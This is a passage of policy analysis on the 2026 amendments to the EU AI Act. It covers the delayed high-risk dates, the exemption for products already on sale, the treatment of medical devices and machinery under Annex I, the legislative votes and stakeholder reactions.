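Customers expect video search software to get better at matching, so the company may want to retrain the model every year. If retraining counts as a significant change, most exempt products will come under the Act within a few years, because few customers will pay for a version that hasn't been updated since 2027. If it doesn't count, the exemption could last as long as the company keeps the product name.

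Under a strict reading, however, a company could have a financial reason to leave a fault in place. If it discovered that its software made more mistakes with Black faces, it might have to retrain the model to correct this, and retraining could end the exemption. The Commission could solve this with guidance stating which corrections a provider may make without losing the exemption. That guidance would be useful well before the first providers have to decide.

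### Objections from rights groups and MEPs

Digital rights groups opposed a delay before the Commission proposed one. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* quotes a 2025 letter to the Commission in which European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and others warned that every further delay risked undermining people's rights and the EU's credibility.

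On 15 April 2026, shortly after Parliament's vote, EDRi (2026) published an open letter asking the institutions to reject the amending law altogether. Its 41 signatories include Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch. They objected that the changes would leave people "without adequate and timely protection" from high-risk systems, and gave biometric identification as their first example. They also objected that the Commission had not assessed the impact.

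After the institutions reached a deal in May, EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* made the argument about time more directly. Authorities already use AI in policing and migration, so with each month of delay they use it for another month without the Act's rules on oversight and documentation. EDRi calls the delay "not a neutral administrative step". It also complains that emotion recognition aimed at migrants stays legal. That is correct, but the Act allowed it from the start.

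Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, was more concerned about the exemption. He told Soares that it was "a loophole" and that the later date gave companies a reason to sell systems early, especially the riskiest ones, because those have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, expected a similar rush and thought a large share of the high-risk systems sold before December 2027 would never have to comply. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of a hiring tool that might stay exempt from it indefinitely.

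Lagodinsky is right about the incentive, but companies may not act on it, because a rushed product still needs buyers, and a large employer or stadium may insist on compliant software to protect itself from lawsuits. Vranken's prediction depends on how often providers change their designs and how strictly authorities treat those changes, and nobody has data on either. The prediction is also too broad for biometrics, where many customers are public authorities and the exemption ends in 2030.

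#### The replies

Supporters of the delay have answered mainly with the cost argument from recital 40. Kokalari, the EPP rapporteur, added that Europe had to make AI easier to use to be competitive, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications*. She was speaking of new features in safe products, and software that identifies people in a crowd hardly fits that description.

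The cost argument is a fair answer for the technical requirements, and EDRi does not really dispute the facts behind it. EDRi blames the Commission for not having the standards ready and thinks the solution was to finish them. Finishing them would have been better, but it was no longer possible by spring 2026. Without the delay, a biometrics company would have needed a notified body from August 2026, and a provider of police software would have needed an authority that some governments had not yet named. New products could have been held up for months, including ones with better safeguards than those already in use.

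The argument does not work for the duties of the police. A judge can decide whether officers may search a week of station footage for a suspect without a harmonised standard, and a police force can describe whom its searches will affect without a European measure of bias. Amendment 95 would have kept the original date for duties like these. Parliament and the Council would also have had to keep part of the high-risk classification in force, but that is a minor drafting problem. National law may already require a court's approval, and member states may adopt stricter rules than the Act's, but then the protection varies from country to country.

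Parliament and the Council explain in recital 39 that the exemption gives providers enough time and clarifies the rules. There is also a good general reason to exempt copies that customers already have. A stadium that bought legal software in 2025 should not have to throw it away because the law changed, and a small firm may be unable to reach every copy it has sold. But that reason does not explain why the company should be free to sell new copies in 2029, after it has had more than three years to adapt the product.

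The changes reduce the protection of fundamental rights for a product first sold in the added 16 months, although Parliament and the Council describe them in recital 2 of the same law as helping companies "without reducing the level of protection". Exempting only the copies already sold would have answered much of Lagodinsky's objection without forcing anyone to replace software, as would Spain's proposal to make every exempt system comply by August 2030.

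## An AI medical device and the August 2028 date

The later of the two dates, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Suppose a company sells hospitals software that looks for strokes on brain scans. A patient arrives with sudden weakness in one arm, the hospital takes a scan, and the software alerts the on-call neurologist if it finds signs of a blocked artery. If it misses the blockage, the patient may lose the few hours in which treatment works best.

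### The two tests of Article 6(1)

Under the first test, the AI must be a product covered by a law in Annex I, or a safety component of one. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis. The stroke software is therefore a covered product itself and meets the test whether or not it is also a safety component.

Whether AI counts as a safety component matters for a manufacturer that builds it into a scanner. The European Union narrowed the definition in the amending law. A component now counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar aims unrelated to safety does not count. AI that sets the scanner's radiation dose would be a safety component, because a fault could harm the patient.

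The second test is whether the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk, and manufacturers of most devices in Class I, the lowest, certify their own products. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in a higher class, which a notified body must assess. The stroke software therefore meets both tests. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects only a narrow group of self-certified devices to avoid high-risk status.

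Parliament and the Council also excluded products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This exclusion may help makers of connected gadgets, but not a company whose software helps diagnose strokes.

### The extra time for embedded systems

Under the 2024 Act, the high-risk duties would have applied to the stroke software from 2 August 2027, so the August 2028 date gives the company 12 more months. MedTech Europe (2026), the trade association of device makers, gives the old date as 2 August 2026, which would make the delay 24 months.

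The amending law justifies the separate date for embedded systems partly on the grounds that companies need time to adapt, and this reason has some merit. The company already has a risk file, a quality management system and technical documentation under device law. It has to revise all three for the AI Act and have the result checked by a notified body, which must itself show that it is competent to assess AI. A provider of CV-sorting software may have more to write from scratch, but it doesn't need outside approval.

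The August 2028 date may not apply to every AI medical device. Annex III also lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and software that moves suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's reading list arguably does triage. If so, it is high-risk both as an Annex III system and as a medical device. Parliament and the Council agreed that such a product goes through the assessment in the product law, but they did not settle which date applies to it. Under a literal reading of Article 113, the duties for the software as a triage system would start on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for it as a medical device. A public hospital using it would also have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires only for Annex III systems. The Commission could resolve the question in its final classification guidelines. Until it does, a company with such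 a product should not assume that the later date applies.

### One assessment under two laws

Under Article 43(3), the company goes through a single assessment under device law, which also covers the AI Act's technical requirements. Article 8(2) lets the company include its AI testing and documentation in the files it already keeps.

The content of the two laws still overlaps:

| Subject | Medical device law | What the AI Act adds |
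|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Evidence | Clinical evaluation of safety and performance | Quality criteria for training data and a search for bias |
| After the sale | Surveillance of the device and incident reports | Monitoring of continued compliance with the AI requirements |
| Hospitals | Few comparable duties | Following the instructions and putting competent people in charge of oversight |

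The overlap is largest in risk management and surveillance after sale, and there is almost none in the last row. If the software works well on older patients but misses strokes in younger ones, a good clinical evaluation might reveal the problem. The AI Act would require the company to look for such a gap in its training data and the hospital to have a competent person supervise the software.

Finding a notified body may be harder than combining the paperwork. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices plan to seek designation under the AI Act. *Q&A* (2026), by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital technology companies, cites this figure from the notified bodies' association, Team-NB. If the others don't seek designation, their customers will have to find a new body for products with high-risk AI, or a second one for the AI part.

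Parliament and the Council tried to ease the shortage. A notified body can apply for both designations at once where device law provides for it. Existing bodies may also assess AI in medical devices without the new designation if their authority has already checked their independence and expertise.

According to recital 18 of the amending law, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. It would then help only companies that have their products assessed early. The article itself, however, gives the bodies until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation and sets no end date for the power. A body that has applied in time could argue that it may carry on while it waits for an answer. If that argument is wrong, a company that wants its certificate in the summer of 2028 could not get it from a body still awaiting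 designation.

### Sections A and B of Annex I

All of this applies to the stroke software because medical device law is in Section A of Annex I, whose products come directly under the Act's high-risk requirements. In 2024 Section A listed 12 sets of product rules, including those for machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and diagnostic tests.

For high-risk AI in Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, only a few provisions apply directly: the classification rule in Article 6(1), an article on testing in real-world conditions, and the closing Articles 102 to 112. The other requirements take effect only through the sectoral laws, and the 2024 Act sets no deadline for updating those. AI that brakes a car therefore formally becomes high-risk in August 2028, but its maker's practical duties start only when the Commission updates the rules for vehicles.

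A product's place in Annex I can therefore matter more to its maker than the date. On 26 March 2026, in the same vote that fixed the dates, Parliament decided to delete Section A and move all 12 of its entries to Section B.

### What Parliament's transfer would have changed

The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) contains the committees' text, which the plenary vote largely confirmed, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). The committees moved names from one list to another and added a set of articles amending the product laws, with a clause that Section B had never had.

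In the article on machinery, for example, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems "shall be deemed to constitute essential health and safety requirements" under machinery law. A manufacturer would have had to meet them as part of machinery law, even if the Commission wrote no further rules. If the Commission did write some, it would have had to take the AI Act into account and could not have gone beyond it.

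For the stroke software, a clause like this in device law would have kept the requirements on training data, accuracy, logging and human oversight. The August 2028 date would still have mattered indirectly, because the clause covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), and that classification starts on that date. But the clause leaves out the duties in the next part of Chapter III, including those of deployers. The AI Act would therefore not have required a hospital to put a competent person in charge of the software, in August 2028 or later, and the EU would have had to write any such duty into another law.

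For medical devices, Parliament therefore fixed a date and, in the same vote, removed most of what would have happened on it.

### The dispute over the transfer

DIGITALEUROPE published its paper in April to defend the transfer during the negotiations. It argues that the transfer would replace two overlapping routes to compliance with one and leave the substance unchanged. Article 43(3) merges the procedures but provides no way to remove a requirement that duplicates one in device law. Some terms, such as "risk", also have different meanings in the two laws, so a company may have to write its risk analysis twice in slightly different wording. MedTech Europe adds that the AI Act makes compliance more complex without raising safety standards, which could slow patients' access to new technology.

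The complaint about duplication is fair, but DIGITALEUROPE overstates it. Early in its paper, it calls the two assessments legally distinct procedures that a company cannot merge, but a few pages later it explains how Article 43(3) merges them. DIGITALEUROPE is also wrong that all the obligations would have remained, since the clause in Parliament's text covers only the technical requirements.

DIGITALEUROPE also objects to the cost of the outside assessments that companies must get when standards are missing. Makers of some machines or toys do face this added cost, but the maker of the stroke software needs a notified body whether or not CEN and CENELEC publish standards.

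#### Testing companies and notified bodies

The testing industry's organised opposition came mostly from TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to the German TÜV inspection companies, and the TIC Council, the industry's international association. DIGITALEUROPE, which opposed them, summarises their arguments. TÜV AI.Lab found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contain no AI-specific requirements, so it regarded the transfer as an exemption in practice. The TIC Council warned of a regulatory gap of 5 to 10 years and of AI testing expertise being scattered across sectors.

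DIGITALEUROPE replies that the 11 laws reflect the situation before the transfer, which was meant to add the missing requirements. It also argues that the Commission can add them through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers given to it in a law. These are much quicker to adopt than 12 new laws. Both points are sound, and the clause in Parliament's text would have filled part of the gap immediately. But DIGITALEUROPE calls the extra delay "negligible" without estimating how long the delegated acts would take, and Parliament had set no deadline for them.

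Both sides had money at stake. DIGITALEUROPE accuses the certification industry of protecting its income from compulsory assessments, which is plausible, but DIGITALEUROPE's own members would save the fees. Notified bodies were also divided. Team-NB, whose members assess medical devices, shares the manufacturers' view that there are too few bodies for the work.

#### Patients, doctors and workers

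In Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), published two days before the plenary vote, three academics argue against moving medical devices. They argue that hospitals already use AI in diagnosis, so safeguards should not wait for delegated acts with no guaranteed date or scope. They also argue that device law tests whether a product is safe and performs as intended, but is poorly suited to finding biased training data or unequal results across patient groups.

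The best argument against moving the AI Act's product requirements into device law is that many risks arise when doctors in hospitals use a device, not when a company sells it. A neurologist who has seen the stroke software be right 50 times may stop looking closely at scans it does not flag. Device law mainly covers manufacturers, while the AI Act also places duties on the people who use the system. The manufacturers have no good answer to this argument, because moving the product requirements would not address those users' duties.

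The academics overstate their case when they claim that AI devices would no longer face "meaningful high-risk obligations". A binding requirement to check training data for bias is meaningful, whichever law contains it. They are also inconsistent about urgency, because keeping devices in Section A would not have made the safeguards apply immediately. Parliament was postponing them to August 2028.

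Other groups had similar objections. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the German Trade Union Confederation warned on 23 March that people who work alongside machines would lose protection. Thirty-two organisations, including the consumer group BEUC and associations of doctors and hospitals, signed an open letter on 7 April about a "structural gap" in the protection of consumers and patients. Parts of the Commission also opposed the transfer, and its AI Office argued that Article 8 already dealt with the overlap.

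### The machinery compromise

The Council had not asked for the transfer. A paper by the Council of the EU (2026) lists it among five political topics for the trilogue on 28 April. That meeting ended without a deal. MedTech Europe describes the relationship between the AI Act and the product laws as a central issue throughout the negotiations. On the night of 6 May, the institutions agreed to move machinery to Section B and keep the other 11 entries in Section A.

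The amending law gives the "specific nature" of machinery and the need for simpler rules as reasons for the choice, but these would apply equally well to several other products. The choice looks more like a political compromise in which Parliament got the move for one large industry and the Council kept the structure of the Act.

The deal is still better drafted than Parliament's original plan in two respects. First, the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028, which answers the objection that the rules might never come. Second, the acts must reflect more of the AI Act than Parliament's clause did, including the provider's duties on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

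A factory robot might use AI to stop its arm when a worker comes too close. Its maker should face broadly the same technical requirements as the maker of the stroke software, from the same date, but under machinery law. The factory that uses the robot will not have a deployer's duties under the AI Act, and the Commission has no instruction to copy those duties into machinery law.

The final law has no fallback if the Commission misses its deadline. Under Parliament's clause, the AI Act's requirements would have counted as machinery requirements automatically, but in the final law they count only once the Commission has adopted delegated acts. Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, or four if either asks for more time. To be sure of meeting the August 2028 date, the Commission has to adopt the acts by the beginning of April 2028, and manufacturers need to know the content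 well before that. Given how late the classification guidelines were, there is a real risk that the acts will be late too.

Industry welcomed the deal but wanted more. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, said the deal avoids duplicate testing and documentation but falls short of what was possible. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving for a typical smaller manufacturer at up to €600,000 in the first year. This upper estimate comes from an organisation that had campaigned for the change, and the new machinery requirements will use up some of the saving. DIGITALEUROPE complained that makers of medical devices got nothing similar.

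### What the deal left for medical devices

Device makers got two promises of help with the overlap. Under one, the Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act's risk management, quality management and documentation requirements with those already in product law. The stroke software company could learn from them, for instance, how to add a bias check to its existing risk file, but the guidelines cannot release it from any duty.

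Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where a company may skip or reduce an AI Act duty because product law protects people at least as well. The overall level of protection must not fall. The Commission could use this power to relax many of the company's risk management duties and perhaps its quality management duties. Relaxing the training data duties would be harder to justify, because medical device law offers less protection there. The power does not cover deployers' duties, so hospitals will keep theirs.

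This is more careful than the transfer, because the Commission has to show for each duty that device law is an adequate replacement. It also takes longer, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such an act, and either can extend that period by another three.

| Date | What it means for the stroke software |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on combining the two laws are due |
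| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts on duplicated duties are due |
| 2 November 2027 to 2 February 2028 | Those acts can enter into force, if the Commission was on time and nobody objects |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties apply |

In the slower case, the company will know its exact duties only six months before they start, and it needs part of that time for the notified body's assessment. It can start earlier on work that device law is unlikely to replace, such as testing the software separately on younger and older patients.

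### The separate revision of medical device law

The stroke software could still move to Section B. In December 2025, a month after the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed a general revision of medical device law that would move medical devices and diagnostic tests there. The Commission was then defending the direct application of the AI Act to products in one set of negotiations while offering to give it up for devices in the other. In May 2026, DIGITALEUROPE complained that the deal had left device makers with overlapping duties despite the Commission's proposal.

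Parliament and the Council have to agree on the revision separately, so the proposal alone changes nothing for the company. The July 2026 law keeps medical devices in Section A, so the company has to prepare for August 2028.

If the two institutions adopt the move before then, the high-risk duties will never apply directly to the software. Its maker will have to follow whatever AI requirements the EU puts into device law, and the hospital will lose its AI Act duties unless the EU adds them to that law too. If they adopt it afterwards, the maker will have to comply with the AI Act first and then switch to the device rules. Either way, patients would be better protected if the revision included a deadline like the one for machinery, preferably with Parliament's automatic clause in case the Commission misses it.

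A change to the risk classes for software could have an even larger effect. A device that no longer needs assessment by a notified body fails the second test of Article 6(1), so it stops being high-risk under that article. Software that helps to diagnose strokes is unlikely to lose the assessment requirement, but apps for less serious conditions could.

The company therefore knows the date its duties are supposed to begin, but not whether they will still be in the AI Act by then. It could sensibly start with the tests and data checks that either law is likely to require, and leave the paperwork specific to the AI Act until the Commission publishes its guidelines.

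## The fixed dates in the final law of July 2026

By the end of March, Parliament and the Council had both settled on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so they did not have to bargain over the dates. The trilogue was mostly about other matters, above all the treatment of machinery. But the dates were part of a larger law that had to be in force by 2 August 2026. If the talks on machinery had dragged on into the summer, the old timetable would have taken effect.

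### From the May deal to publication

The deal followed a failed attempt in April, according to *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by SCL, the technology lawyers' society. The successful round took nine hours and ended early on 7 May. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that critics saw the deal as Europe giving in to Big Tech. The European Commission welcomed the deal the same day, and its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) stresses that the proposal was only five months old.

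The provisional deal was not binding, so Parliament and the Council still had to adopt it as law. On 13 May the Council undertook by letter to approve Parliament's position, according to Parliament's later resolution. To avoid a second reading, which can take months, Parliament usually adopts the agreed text as its position and the Council accepts it without changes.

Parliament's two committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026)). The full Parliament followed on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the final adoption on 29 June in Luxembourg, at a meeting of employment and health ministers. Ministers can adopt an agreed law at any Council meeting, whatever their portfolios.

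The law was signed on 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July.

### How close the old date came

An EU law normally enters into force on the twentieth day after publication unless it sets a different date. A law published on 24 July would therefore have entered into force on 13 August, 11 days too late. Parliament and the Council shortened the wait to three days, and in recital 46 they justify the urgency by the "imminent general application" of the AI Act. With the shorter wait, the law could have been published as late as 30 July and still been in time.

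Suppose that publication had slipped to 10 August, so that the law entered into force on 13 August. In the meantime, the 2024 wording of Article 113 would have applied:

- A company launching new CV-sorting software on 3 August would have needed technical documentation, a quality management system and a finished conformity assessment. Its customers would have had to put competent people in charge of oversight.
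- A company launching new face search software would also have needed an outside assessment.
- Stand-alone systems already on sale would have stayed exempt unless their design changed significantly.
- Makers of embedded systems would have noticed no difference, since their rules were not due until August 2027.

On 13 August the new law would have suspended these duties until December 2027. The 11-day gap would probably have done little harm, because most companies could have delayed a launch and an authority would have had little reason to pursue breaches of rules that no longer applied.

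A second failure in May would have been much more serious. If the negotiators had finished only after the summer break, the gap could have lasted for months. Some companies would have paid for compliance work that the new law then made unnecessary for another year, and others would have kept new products off the market. Since the dates were not in dispute, the Commission could have put them in a separate short law. That would have removed the risk, but also the deadline that pushed both sides to settle the rest.

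Most of the AI Act's remaining provisions took effect on 2 August as planned. The amending law gave providers of AI generators already on sale four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark AI-generated content.

### Article 113 compared with Parliament's March text

The published Article 113 keeps everything Parliament wanted for the high-risk rules but arranges it as the Council preferred. The table follows the published law, and its last column draws on the negotiators' comparison of 8 May, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

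| Part of Article 113 | Parliament, 26 March | Final law | Where the final version comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | The Commission's long-stop date |
| Embedded systems | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | The Commission's long-stop date |
| Commission decision that starts the rules | Removed | Removed | Both positions |
| Classification guidelines, Article 6(5) | Exempt from the delay | Exempt from the delay | Parliament |
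| Place of the two dates | New point (d), beside the old point (c) | New point (c), replacing the old one | Council |
| New bans on AI-made sexual images | No separate date | 2 December 2026 | Council, which had wanted 2 February 2027 |
| Articles 102 to 110, which amend other EU laws | From the amending law's date of application | From 27 July 2026 | Council |

Parliament's draft would have left two different dates for embedded systems in the same article. Replacing point (c) corrected this flaw. On 8 May, Parliament still had to check the change, according to a note in the negotiators' table. It evidently agreed, since the published article no longer contains the old date of 2 August 2027.

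The new point (c) is also narrower than the 2024 version, which covered Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" anywhere in the Act. It now covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. The rules on conformity assessment and on monitoring after sale are outside those sections, so for embedded systems they formally fall under the general date of 2 August 2026, a year earlier than before. This has no practical effect, because no product counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) until August 2028.

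A related provision is less tidy. Article 111(2) exempts products sold before "the date of application of Chapter III", but Article 113 gives that chapter four dates:

| Part of Chapter III | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Section 4, on notified bodies | 2 August 2025 |
| Section 5, on conformity assessment and registration | 2 August 2026 |
| Sections 1 to 3, for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
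| Sections 1 to 3, for embedded systems | 2 August 2028 |

Recital 39 refers to the date on which "the relevant provisions" apply, so a court would almost certainly use one of the last two. But the dates should have been in the article itself, because the exemption can be worth years of sales to a company.

#### What happened to recital 22a

Parliament's request that the Commission have support ready "in due time" is also in the final law, as part of recital 40. The negotiators deleted recital 22a and added its sentence to the end of recital 22, which was later renumbered as recital 40. Recital 22 of the published law is about the registration of AI systems.

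Recital 40 now contains both institutions' sentences on compliance support, one after the other, and neither creates a duty.

### Why abstentions rose from 23 to 174

Parliament was much less united in June than in March:

| | 26 March | 16 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 569 | 423 | −146 |
| Against | 45 | 57 | +12 |
| Abstentions | 23 | 174 | +151 |

The dates do not explain the change, since they were the same in both texts. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a right-wing group, gave the clearest explanation. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the group, announced in the debate on 15 June that it would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the liberal Renew group and two groups further to the right,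 Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, also thought the law did not go far enough.

In March, Parliament voted to stop the AI Act from applying directly to products under all 12 sets of rules in Section A, but the final law did this only for machinery. A member who had supported the March position mainly for that change therefore had a good reason to abstain in June.

The ECR has about 80 seats, so even if all its members abstained, more than half of the 174 abstentions came from elsewhere. Some probably came from the Patriots and their allies. The Patriots' motion to reject the deal had failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Only 57 members then voted against the law, so at least 78 of those who had backed the motion did not vote against the law. They may have disliked the deal as a whole but not wanted to oppose a delay that companies had been asking for.

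The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the AI Act and accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", but they welcomed the ban on nudifier apps. Abstaining would have fit both views, but a group's statements do not show how each member voted. Renew is the least likely source of mass abstentions, because its member Michael McNamara had negotiated the law.

In the European Parliament's press release, the two rapporteurs described the result differently. Arba Kokalari told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara spoke of "extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture", which is more accurate. A company that took Kokalari literally might have missed the duties that started on 2 August.

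### Reactions from banks and civil society

Six days after Parliament's vote, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the delay. Without the delay, a bank introducing a new credit-scoring system would have had to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights from August 2026. The delay does not cover the rules on telling customers that they are dealing with a chatbot, which started to apply in August as planned.

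Industry associations had mostly reacted in May, when Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the machinery compromise and asked for more. The Council of the European Union said on the day of its final vote that the law would bring greater legal certainty and more uniform application of the rules.

Nine civil society organisations, including Amnesty International, Access Now and EDRi, published a joint analysis after the law's approval. The summary in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* opens with the view that the law should not have happened. The organisations argue that the Commission should have supported the original Act with guidance, money, enforcement and timely standards instead of reopening it. They give the law some credit for keeping a duty the Commission had wanted to abolish. Companies that decide their system is exempt from high-risk status must still register it in the public database,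 though they will have to enter less information.

Their most interesting argument is that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent, and powerful companies may then treat the waiting period as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". The history of this law partly supports them. In July 2025 company heads asked for a two-year pause, and a year later they had most of it for high-risk systems. But most of the technical requirements for those systems are intact, so companies have mainly gained time rather than weaker rules. The precedent will do more damage if the EU moves the dates again.

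The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit organisation, wrote in September that the AI Act's rules may be too complicated to work as intended, and that the amending law might have made this worse.

### Did the law only buy time?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo develops a similar criticism in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), an essay of 1 September. Raposo considers the AI Act too demanding and finds the changes "more cosmetic than real". The Act's main problems, in this view, come from its design, so a later date leaves them where they were. (The essay gives the delay for stand-alone systems as 17 months, but it is 16.)

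Raposo's first example is the standards, which are unfinished and meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education. A standard that suits one field may be almost meaningless in another. The second example is conformity assessment. The law lets a notified body check a product under the AI Act and a product law together, but that helps only if enough bodies are qualified for both. Raposo concludes that the law gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain". A start-up that does not know which assessments it needs may be just as unsure in December 2027.

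The essay also criticises regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are safe from fines, but they remain liable for any harm they cause and get little else in return. The amending law also postponed the deadline for member states to have a sandbox running, from August 2026 to August 2027. If a country waits until then, a provider of CV-sorting software will have only four months to learn from the sandbox before its duties begin.

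Raposo does not see this as a choice between industry and fundamental rights. Overly complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers and money, and authorities may apply them inconsistently, which does not protect anyone well.

#### The case against Raposo's argument

The extra time has already helped somewhat. On 14 October, six weeks after the essay appeared, the first harmonised standard took effect in the Official Journal. A company that had to comply in August would not have had it in time. Part of the problem in 2026 was that documents were late, and a later date helps with that, though it does not solve a design problem.

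Besides changing the dates, Parliament and the Council narrowed the definition of a safety component and told the Commission to identify duties that product law already covers. They also extended a simpler form of quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. These changes are modest, but identifying the duplicated duties addresses part of Raposo's complaint about parallel rules.

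A thorough redesign was hardly possible before August. Machinery and the other product laws were the main design question in the talks, and the April round had already failed. Adding the structure of standards or the division of work between authorities to the talks would have made another failure more likely. After another failure, the rules would have started with all the faults Raposo describes.

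After the Commission's proposal, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, argued in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that governments' delay in setting up authorities mattered more than the late standards, because the Act legally needs only the authorities. If Caroli is right, much of the problem is how governments have carried out the Act, and redesigning it would not fix that. AlgorithmWatch and its partners would presumably agree, since they ask for better enforcement of the existing rules.

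No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk requirements, so there is also little practical evidence about their design. If Parliament and the Council had rewritten the requirements, they would have had to rely on predictions.

Raposo is most persuasive in doubting that general standards are enough on their own, a doubt Tamponi and colleagues share. A later application date does not resolve it. For embedded systems, the law at least requires further documents that link the AI Act to individual product laws. It requires nothing similar for hiring, credit or policing, where there is often no product law to supplement the AI Act. The delay was probably still the right emergency measure, but the Commission could have asked for standards on particular uses at the same time.

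### What another delay would require

The Commission cannot move the dates by itself. Article 97, as amended, lists the provisions under which it may adopt delegated acts, and Article 113, which sets the dates, is not among them. Some of the listed powers could have a somewhat similar effect. For example, the Commission can remove a use from Annex III, which could free a whole type of system from the high-risk rules. But it can do so only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection, so it could not remove a use just because a standard is late.

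A member state cannot suspend the dates, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly. An authority could be lenient in the first months, but the duties would still apply, and a customer could still insist on compliance.

Moving the dates would therefore take another amending law. The July law rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers rules for the single market, and a further delay would need the same steps:

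1. The Commission makes a proposal. Parliament or the Council can ask for one but cannot force the Commission to make it.
2. The proposal goes to the national parliaments, and the EU's advisory committees give their opinions.
3. Parliament and the Council adopt the same text. At first reading, Parliament needs a majority of the votes cast. The Council needs at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population.
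4. The law enters into force before the date it is meant to change.

It is unclear whether the Commission will want this. Its next obvious opportunity is the "digital fitness check", a review of the combined effect of the EU's digital laws. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, adoption is planned for the first quarter of 2027. The Commission would also have to propose a new delay for stand-alone systems that quarter if the procedure took as long as last time. The review need not lead to any proposal on the dates, but companies that want more time will probably use it to ask.

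A law that changed only the dates could pass much faster. In 2025 the EU took about seven weeks to postpone some of its rules on corporate sustainability reporting. Votes in Parliament might not be the main obstacle either, because the ECR and other groups that found the June law too timid would have little reason to oppose a longer delay.

Even so, the formal steps between the political deal and entry into force took 81 days in 2026. At that pace, Parliament and the Council would need a deal by about 12 September 2027 to stop the rules for stand-alone systems from starting on 2 December.
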